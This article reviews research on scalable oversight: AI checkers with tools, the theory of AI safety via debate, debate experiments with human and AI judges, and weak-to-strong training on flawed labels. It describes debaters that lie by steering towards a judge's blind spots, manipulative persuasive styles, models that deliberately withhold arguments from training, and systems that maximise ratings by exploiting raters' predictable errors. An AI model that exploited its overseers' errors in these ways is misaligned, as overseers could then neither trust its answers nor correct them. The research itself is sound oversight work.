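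Tools can give a checker information that doesn't come from its training. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked claims in AI-written chess commentary. Of the 29 claims that four human annotators all confidently marked as wrong, it missed about 14 (48%) without tools and about 6 (21%) with chess tools. In some of the remaining failures, the tools returned the right evidence but GPT-5.4 misinterpreted it. A separate Gemini judge caught some of these errors, so tools and a second model can complement each other.

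Specialised training helps mainly where a program can settle the question. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small judges to write and run code while judging. One with 8 billion weights scored 84% on mathematics, compared with 65% for the general-purpose GPT-4.1. On factual accuracy, it scored 65% and GPT-4.1 scored 83%. Lu and colleagues, who tested checking without tools, also found that it helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

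None of these experiments measured how far tools or specialised training reduce the correlation between models' errors. They show fewer missed errors, which could come from better checking overall. The reduction in correlation probably also depends on the type of tool. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges most often use code execution and search. A program that multiplies two numbers calculates the result without relying on any model's answer. A web search is less independent, because it may return the same pages from which both models learned the mistake.

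## In theory, can debate survive a judge's errors?

A model that checks another model's answer has to judge all of it. In a debate, two AI systems argue, and this may narrow their dispute to one small point that the judge has to settle. This makes debate attractive when nobody can check the full answer, but the result depends on whether the judge gets that one point right.

### How a debate shrinks the question

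*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems, with a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In one of the paper's examples, debaters called Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a statement the judge can assess, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything that might be said about the two places.

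The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate could work. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173 and then has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

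Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate could help a judge. A judge who checks one system's argument can handle problems in the class NP, such as confirming that a completed Sudoku is correct. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, which probably contains much harder ones, such as finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real debaters have limited computing power.

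*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if one debater writes out a computation of *m* steps and the other points to a faulty step, the judge needs to read at most about log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

### When the judge's errors are random

The number 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. Suppose a debate has narrowed to 91, and the judge has a 70% chance of answering correctly each time, independently of earlier answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the chance that the majority of *n* answers is wrong:

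$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(0.7-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.08n}$$

This bound falls below 1% at 58 answers. It is cautious, and by an exact calculation 31 are enough. The number of answers needed rises steeply as the judge gets closer to guessing. By the same bound, a judge who is right 60% of the time needs 231 answers, and one who is right 51% of the time needs about 23,000.

Theorists often assume this kind of judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a model in which the judge's answers are independent even when the question is the same. It describes an earlier protocol that settles a dispute by averaging 192*d*² log 100 answers, where *d* is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the final result is to small changes in the judge's answers. If that measure is 1, the protocol needs about 20 million answers. No person could give that many, so a trained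 model would have to answer instead.

People's answers may not be independent either. Someone who has just answered a question will remember the answer and probably repeat it. Asking 58 different people avoids this problem, but doesn't help if most of them share a false belief.

### When the judge is always wrong about a question

Now suppose the judge is sure that 91 is prime. Asking 58 times doesn't help, because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time. Alice can claim 173 primes, count 91 among them, and win, because when Bob correctly objects, the debate comes down to whether 91 is prime, and the judge sides with Alice. Alice can also lose when she honestly gives the true total of 172, because Bob can steer the debate to 91 and insist that it is prime.

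In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes asking the judge a different question, which may help here. A judge who wrongly thinks 91 is prime may still agree that 7 × 13 = 91, and may then change the verdict. The stable errors that threaten debate are therefore those that persist even after the judge hears the arguments, not just when the question is repeated. Irving and colleagues worried about such errors in 2018, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

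High average accuracy offers little protection, because the debaters choose which number the judge sees. If a judge is wrong only about 91 out of 1,024 possible numbers, it is right about 99.9% of them, but the debaters can still choose 91 in every debate.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper hints at this effect. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an AI judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Its errors were fairly scattered with random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The researchers think this probably came from a rule about which pixels the debaters could reveal. Even so, debate greatly improved the judge's accuracy while the lying debaters found the mistakes it was most prone to make.

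Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it. Google DeepMind reports in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an opponent can still make an AI judge harder to exploit.

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, discusses this idea as "debate-by-jury" in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury, like a panel of AI models, helps only when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. Voting can amplify a bias its members share.

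In June 2026, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata published a paper on the same problem, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions*. Liu and colleagues cite it for the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 post starts with a procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. To deal with systematic errors, it adds the assumption that there aren't too many of them:

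$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\text{the judge is wrong about } x\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ describes how often each question *x* comes up, and ε is a small share, such as 0.1%. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong. The debate then follows these rules:

1. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a test that picks out some questions for rejection.
3. Whenever the procedure asks the judge one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
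4. The test may reject at most a share ε of questions, as weighted by μ.

If Bob could find all the judge's errors, Bob could correct them, since they fit within the allowance. Bob can also use the allowance dishonestly, by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. So if both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when the claim has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob uses the allowance to change.

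Suppose the questions are the 1,024 numbers, all equally common, and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on one number. If Alice claims there are at least 173 primes, Bob wins by overruling the judge on 91. Alice can still establish that there are at least 160, because changing one answer can't bring the count below 160.

The drawback is that Alice can't defend some true claims that hold by a narrow margin. If the judge's one error were to reject one of the 172 primes, the judge would count 171, and Bob could lower that count to 170. Alice would then lose if she correctly claimed that there were at least 171.

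The choice of μ is a serious difficulty. It could describe the questions people normally encounter or the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, and Irving points out that the two could be very different. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up less than 0.1% of normal questions but nearly all of the questions the judge sees. A low error rate on normal questions would then be weak evidence of safety. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring, but they would still have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong about them. This is harder to believe if the debaters chose those questions because people misjudge them.

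Bob's test also has to be practical. A list of every rejected question would be far too long, so Irving proposes taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Cliff decides whether to reject each question, starting from the snapshot each time so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. Someone also has to test Cliff on questions sampled from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

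In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many questions have no known answers to check the judge against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time might provide better answers for comparison, if developers know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

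Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. His analogy was a judge who can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, Bob could overrule every relevant answer, because these are a tiny share of the answers about all programs. Similarly, if μ covers the first million numbers and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overrule the judge on 1,000 of them. He could use 172 of these to deny every prime below 1,024, so Alice couldn't prove that there are any primes in that range.

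Irving's reply didn't address this objection, which seems the more serious of the two because any specialised subject is a small part of what people ask about. A narrower μ would reduce Bob's allowance, but the judge may well be wrong more often in a difficult specialism than on questions in general.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that human error needs a more complex theory. Some causes tend to produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce directed and predictable ones, and a single ε does not distinguish between them.

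### The judge's place in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues use debate as the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch needs four claims to hold:

- Training has brought the system close to its best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
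- The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

Persistent errors by the judge undermine the claim that good play means few mistakes, because playing well includes telling any falsehood the judge rewards. Better training would make the system better at telling such falsehoods, and continued training wouldn't help if the judge still had the same misconception.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or simulations of them, reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach the judge. They also limit the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect less systematic bias. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from the sketch.

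They also assume that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. These contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation, so even a perfect judge would never hear about it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol to deal with this. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The protocol works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in these probabilities. Theorists call such arguments stable, a term unrelated to stable errors. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer when an argument isn't stable.

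*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 do both. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

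Suppose each paper rests on further evidence of the same kind, for a total of three levels. Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one debate is then at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. Running 293 debates gives a 99% chance of catching the lie, whereas checking everything would mean examining nearly a million pieces of evidence.

Neither protocol removes the judge's stable errors. Li and colleagues represent the judge as a fixed function that answers yes or no to every question, and define correctness by those answers. Suppose 66 papers support the claim, but the judge would always reject ten of them. If Alice cites all 66, Bob can pick one of the ten and win every time. Alice can avoid this by conceding the ten, since the other 56 are still a majority, but that means making false statements about them. The argument also becomes twice as sensitive, because seven errors among the 56 would now overturn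 it. If the judge would reject 17 of the 66, Alice can't win with the true claim.

The evidence also needs to be independent, according to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*. The post, whose author doesn't work on debate protocols, formalises a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open. Their method for building stable arguments assumes independent evidence, but the judge's answers can't confirm that assumption. If all 66 papers used the same dataset, for example, a doubt about that dataset would affect every one of them.

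The problem of systematic human error is also unsolved. UK AISI, where Irving and Buhl work, asks in a research agenda whether prover-estimator debate could let the estimator block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### When both debaters share a false belief

Debate can also fail when the judge would answer every question correctly. If Alice and Bob both believe 91 is prime, they both say there are 173 primes and have nothing to argue about. The judge may know that 91 is 7 × 13, but neither debater asks about it.

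The usual design makes this more likely. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. The easiest way is to use two copies of the same model, but they will have the same stable errors. In their 2018 paper, they also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, so that deliberate lies are easy to discover. But a mistaken belief isn't a lie, and a copy that shares it would see nothing suspicious. Using two different models might help, though models from different companies also share many errors and may not be equally strong.

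Noisy errors are less of a problem here. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of counting 91 as prime, independently of the other. Both are then wrong in 36% of debates, compared with every debate if the error is fully stable. They disagree in 48%, which gives the judge a chance to decide which copy is right.

Training could reduce shared errors, because a debater that notices one can win by pointing it out. But training can reinforce only the objections that a debater tries. Buhl and colleagues worry about models that deliberately avoid trying some arguments so that training won't reinforce them, and an unintentional blind spot could have the same effect. One test they propose for deliberate avoidance is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, and see whether Alice starts to lose. This might also reveal some blind spots, but it would expose a shared false belief only if Bob can learn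 to recognise it and the judge accepts Bob's objection.

The theory largely doesn't cover subquestions that both debaters always get wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with problems in which an AI system can correctly answer every subquestion when asked.

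## What have debate experiments found?

In most debate experiments, researchers tell one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one. This setup excludes cases where both debaters share a false belief and neither argues for the truth. The experiments test whether a judge recognises the truth when one side defends it, but not whether either debater would have raised it unprompted.

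Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about short stories that the judges couldn't read, and used a tool to verify the debaters' quotations. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that debate consistently beat consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

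### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing models' real mistakes. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or objected. A weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the solution was right. The researchers didn't tell the strong model to write wrong solutions, so any errors in them were its own.

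Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For right solutions, precision *P* is the share of the judge's acceptances that are deserved, and recall *R* is the share of right solutions that it accepts. They combine as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 82% for right solutions and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

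The table compares debate with consultancy for the five pairings of models. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, among a sample of its correct verdicts:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
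| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Consultancy made judges more willing to accept whatever the proposer wrote. A critic could give them a specific reason for doubt, such as an input that would make the program fail.

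Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the debaters had said. Their scores didn't fall, but a weak judge evidently can't be relied on to use an objection.

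Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. In theory, debate works by narrowing a dispute over many turns, but here nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

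The results also suggest that a model can catch some of its own mistakes. The debaters solved 60–74% of the problems themselves and were right 76–91% of the time when they judged a finished solution. The judging accuracy is less impressive given that a critic that always agreed would be right 60–74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the questions, so nobody knows how many of the errors their critics caught were stable.

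### When the judge starts out wrong

Debate also has to work when judges already believe something false. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with 100 pairs of true and false statements about science and technology. Participants first chose between two general claims, for example about whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the topic, and chose again after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single consultant. The study's five experiments with people, some of which added group discussion, produced 507 judgements.

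In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 participants, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. With only 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that debate moved people toward the right answers, but it doesn't show that debate made them good judges.

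The participants' general beliefs made a large difference:

| General belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Mistaken | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |

Debate corrected 13 of the 45 people with a mistaken general belief and misled two. But 25 of the 45 still chose the false statement after a strong model defended the true one. None of the changes within these groups was statistically significant by itself.

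In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debate on a divisive subject, COVID-19, with 34 people who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued about claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. However, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others to begin with (62% compared with 64%), so their general outlook didn't make them wrong about these particular claims. Their confidence in their first answer is a better guide to how firmly they held a mistake:

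| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Wrong answers corrected by consultancy | Right answers lost in debate | Right answers lost in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 62% | 54% | 12% | 41% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50% | 47% | 20% | 36% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33% | 42% | 13% | 27% |

Debate corrected most of the hesitant mistakes but only a third of the confident ones. It did no better than consultancy on confident mistakes, and possibly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Its clearest advantage was that it rarely led people to abandon a right answer. The pattern was similar in the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, where people who began with less confidence gained about four points more from debate, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

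In both studies, the consultant defended a wrong answer about half the time, so the comparison with debate would change for a more accurate model. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If a consultant is right with probability *a*, the judges' expected accuracy is therefore about

$$0.84a + 0.37(1-a)$$

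This reaches 70%, the figure for debate, when *a* is about 0.7. By this rough estimate, people would get more right answers overall from a consultant that is right more than 70% of the time than from a debate. But an overseer's job is to catch the cases where the model is wrong. In those cases, only 37% of judges ended up with the right answer under consultancy, compared with 70% in a debate, where one side had to defend the right answer.

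### How much a judge's confidence is worth

A misled judge may feel as sure as a well-informed one. In the Claude Opus 4.5 experiments, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

A judge's confidence after a debate gives some indication of whether the judge is right. When the researchers combined results from several groups that had read debates, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. About a quarter of these confident judgements were therefore still wrong. Raising the cut-off to 85 brought accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgements.

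The same confidence filter worked better in Khan and colleagues' debates. In one version, judgements made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. The judges could rely on verified quotations, which gave them better grounds for confidence.

Rahman and colleagues found that people were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people did slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

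Discussing a verdict can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In another of the Claude Opus 4.5 experiments, people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Voting without discussion looked more promising. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took majority votes. The groups' accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. But as with AI panels, a vote can't correct a misconception that most members share.

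### AI judges and panels of copies

Human judges are slow and expensive, so in practice AI models would probably judge most debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no consistent benefit for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models showed no reliable change. One small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%, about the accuracy of guessing.

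The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers also gave them false general beliefs through their instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These results may be weak evidence about real misconceptions, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the false perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Some models may have put more weight on the first instruction.

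Panels of identical judges had a further problem. After a debate, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the verdict in panels of three or seven, without having to agree. The table shows how often a judge who disagreed with the majority switched sides:

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 26% | 18% |
| Seven identical judges | 17% | 9% |
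| Three different judges | 19% | 26% |
| Seven different judges | 11% | 28% |

In panels of identical judges, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though they had started out more confident. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. When three identical judges had to reach a consensus, more than half of the dissenters switched, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

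The evidence that wrong answers have an advantage in identical panels is weak. An analysis that took the judges' confidence into account found no statistically significant difference between right and wrong minorities. The benefit of mixed panels may not come from using different models, because their judges also had different personas. The evidence that judges are drawn to the majority view is much stronger. Among three identical judges who didn't have to agree, a dissenter was about three times as likely to switch as a judge on the majority side. An overseer who sees only the final verdicts could mistake this conformity for independent agreement, so it is safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

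### Persuasive styles

Presentation can still sway a judge who has no prior belief. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used one of four persuasive styles, such as longer arguments or technical jargon, to defend either the culprit or the innocent suspect.

On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used one of the styles, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. If people would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would side with the debater who used it. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

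The evidence in these stories left people close to guessing, which probably made them easier to sway. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues used, if 90% of people would otherwise reach a verdict, the same push would change that share by only about three percentage points. The researchers also kept only those manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so an unselected set might have had a smaller effect. But the debaters were instructed to use these styles, and a model trained to win debates might discover more effective ones.

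Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two where the correct side spoke first may just have been easier.

Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a persuasive style. Those who could were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% compared with 63%), so recognising the manipulation may offer some protection. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The participants who mentioned it may have been more careful readers, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that directing people to such evidence would make them more accurate.

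Adding more judges wouldn't average out this kind of error, because the style biases them in the same direction. The error also doesn't depend on a misconception about the subject, so testing judges' knowledge beforehand wouldn't reveal it.

### Errors that both debaters believe

When debaters are assigned opposing sides, one of them always argues against a false answer. The experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 also required each debater to keep to its general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. For a stable error, it matters more what happens when no debater is assigned to oppose it.

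Judges seem to find a model's own mistakes harder to catch than wrong answers it was told to argue for. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant chose a wrong answer itself than when the researchers assigned it one. They suggest that questions that fool the stronger consultant model are harder than average. Consultants also convinced judges of their wrong choices as easily as their right ones. Adding an opponent helped judges catch many more of the wrong choices, but the researchers had assigned that opponent to argue the other side.

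The GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues also involved a model's own wrong answers. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but there was no clear benefit overall. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so part of the benefit when it was wrong may have come from deferring to the model less.

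In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with a wrong answer were much more likely to correct it when the consultant argued for the right one. In 83 consultancies, the consultant did so, and 62 of the judges (75%) ended up right. In another 90, the consultant argued for the judge's wrong answer, and only 17 of the judges (19%) ended up right. The consultant was following instructions rather than expressing a belief, but to the judge, the second case looks much like an error that everyone shares.

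Elasky and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, since their critic could agree with a wrong solution. When critics made mistakes, they usually agreed with wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to correct ones. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. The judges gained the critic's ability to spot errors but probably also missed many of the errors it missed. When the proposer and critic make the same mistake, the judge reads two endorsements of it from a model stronger than itself.

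None of these experiments specifically selected errors that a model makes consistently. A direct test would start with questions that a model gets wrong in the same way across many repeats and rewordings. Two copies of the model would then debate each question, each free to choose its side, and the researchers would count how often either copy objected to the wrong answer and how often the judge accepted the objection. Repeating the debates with a different model as the critic would show how much of any failure to correct the errors comes from using copies.

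## What does a model learn from an overseer's errors?

Overseers' judgements also serve as training data, so the next model may learn an overseer's mistakes. Whether it does depends on the pattern of the mistakes at least as much as on their number.

### Random and systematic mistakes in labels

Suppose a company wants a model to sort expense claims into valid and invalid, and asks clerks to label examples. A hurried clerk gets 30% of the labels wrong, at random. A careful clerk makes no careless mistakes but wrongly believes that the company doesn't pay for taxis. Taxi fares, all of them valid, make up 10% of the claims.

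| | Hurried clerk | Careful clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong labels on taxi fares | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong labels on other claims | 30% | 0% |
| Errors by a model trained on plenty of these labels | Close to 0% | 10% |

The careful clerk makes a third as many mistakes as the hurried clerk, but the careful clerk's labels produce a worse model. The hurried clerk still labels most claims of every kind correctly, so a model that learns the more common label for each kind recovers the company's real rule. The careful clerk mislabels every taxi fare. "Reject taxis" is an easy rule for a model to learn, and more data only makes the model more confident in it.

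Random mistakes do cost something, because they make the model need more examples. If a share η of two-way labels is flipped, the right label leads the wrong one by 1 − 2η, and in standard theory the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

When 30% of an overseer's labels are wrong, a model needs about six times as many labels as it would with no mistakes. At 45% it needs a hundred times as many, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

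A model can learn a mistake that its overseer makes only some of the time, and then make it every time. Suppose the careful clerk sometimes remembers the real policy and rejects only 60% of taxi fares. Taxi fares are 10% of claims, so 6% of all labels are wrong. But "invalid" is still the more common label for a taxi fare, so a model that always gives the most likely label rejects every taxi fare and gets 10% of claims wrong.

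### Will training find raters' regular errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in item 20 of a list of reasons to expect disaster that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best way to predict their ratings is therefore to predict their mistakes too. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would seek out the cases that people wrongly rate highly, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful system like this to be lethal.

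Critics reply that neural networks learn well despite bad labels. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues found that a network could still learn to recognise handwritten digits when each correct label came with twenty random ones. Spread over ten digits, the random labels add about two to each, so the correct digit gets about three labels and every other digit about two. If networks can learn from such a small difference, the critics ask why biased human ratings should cause a disaster and not just a small loss of performance.

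Yudkowsky's defenders point out that the correct label was always at least as common as any other in these experiments. When the researchers concentrated the label noise on one wrong digit, accuracy was still close to 90% if the correct label was slightly more common than the wrong one, but fell to about 50% if the two were equally common. The worrying cases are those where most raters are wrong, as with a popular misconception or a detailed citation that nobody has time to check. In these cases, as with the careful clerk's labels, the wrong answer is more common than the right one.

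The digit experiments are therefore evidence against a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. They show that regular errors are harmless while they remain a minority for each kind of case, but not what happens once they are the majority. A model might still avoid learning those errors if its earlier training had already taught it the right answers, but the digit networks had no earlier training.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

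Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this possibility at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap the student closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

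If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be 60% accurate and would recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But on the task closest to real oversight, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of it.

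The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confident answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's, reduced the copying. When the difference in size was largest, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

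Both sides of the argument about Yudkowsky's list have cited these results as support. One defender of Yudkowsky's argument estimated from the graphs that, with a supervisor right 60% of the time, a typical student repeated about 70% of the supervisor's mistakes. Those repeated mistakes would make up 28% of all answers, compared with about 6% for mistakes the student made by itself. But a student trained on correct labels would also fail some of those questions, so not all of the 28% is copying. Critics stress that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, whereas they would expect larger students to repeat more if stronger models were better at finding regular errors.

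That trend may not carry over to human supervisors. In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues found that students did worse when they could easily predict the supervisor's errors than when the errors were random. The researchers expect future models to be very good at predicting people, whose writing fills the training data, and warn that copying human errors may then be harder to avoid than copying was in their tests.

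### Which mistakes students inherit

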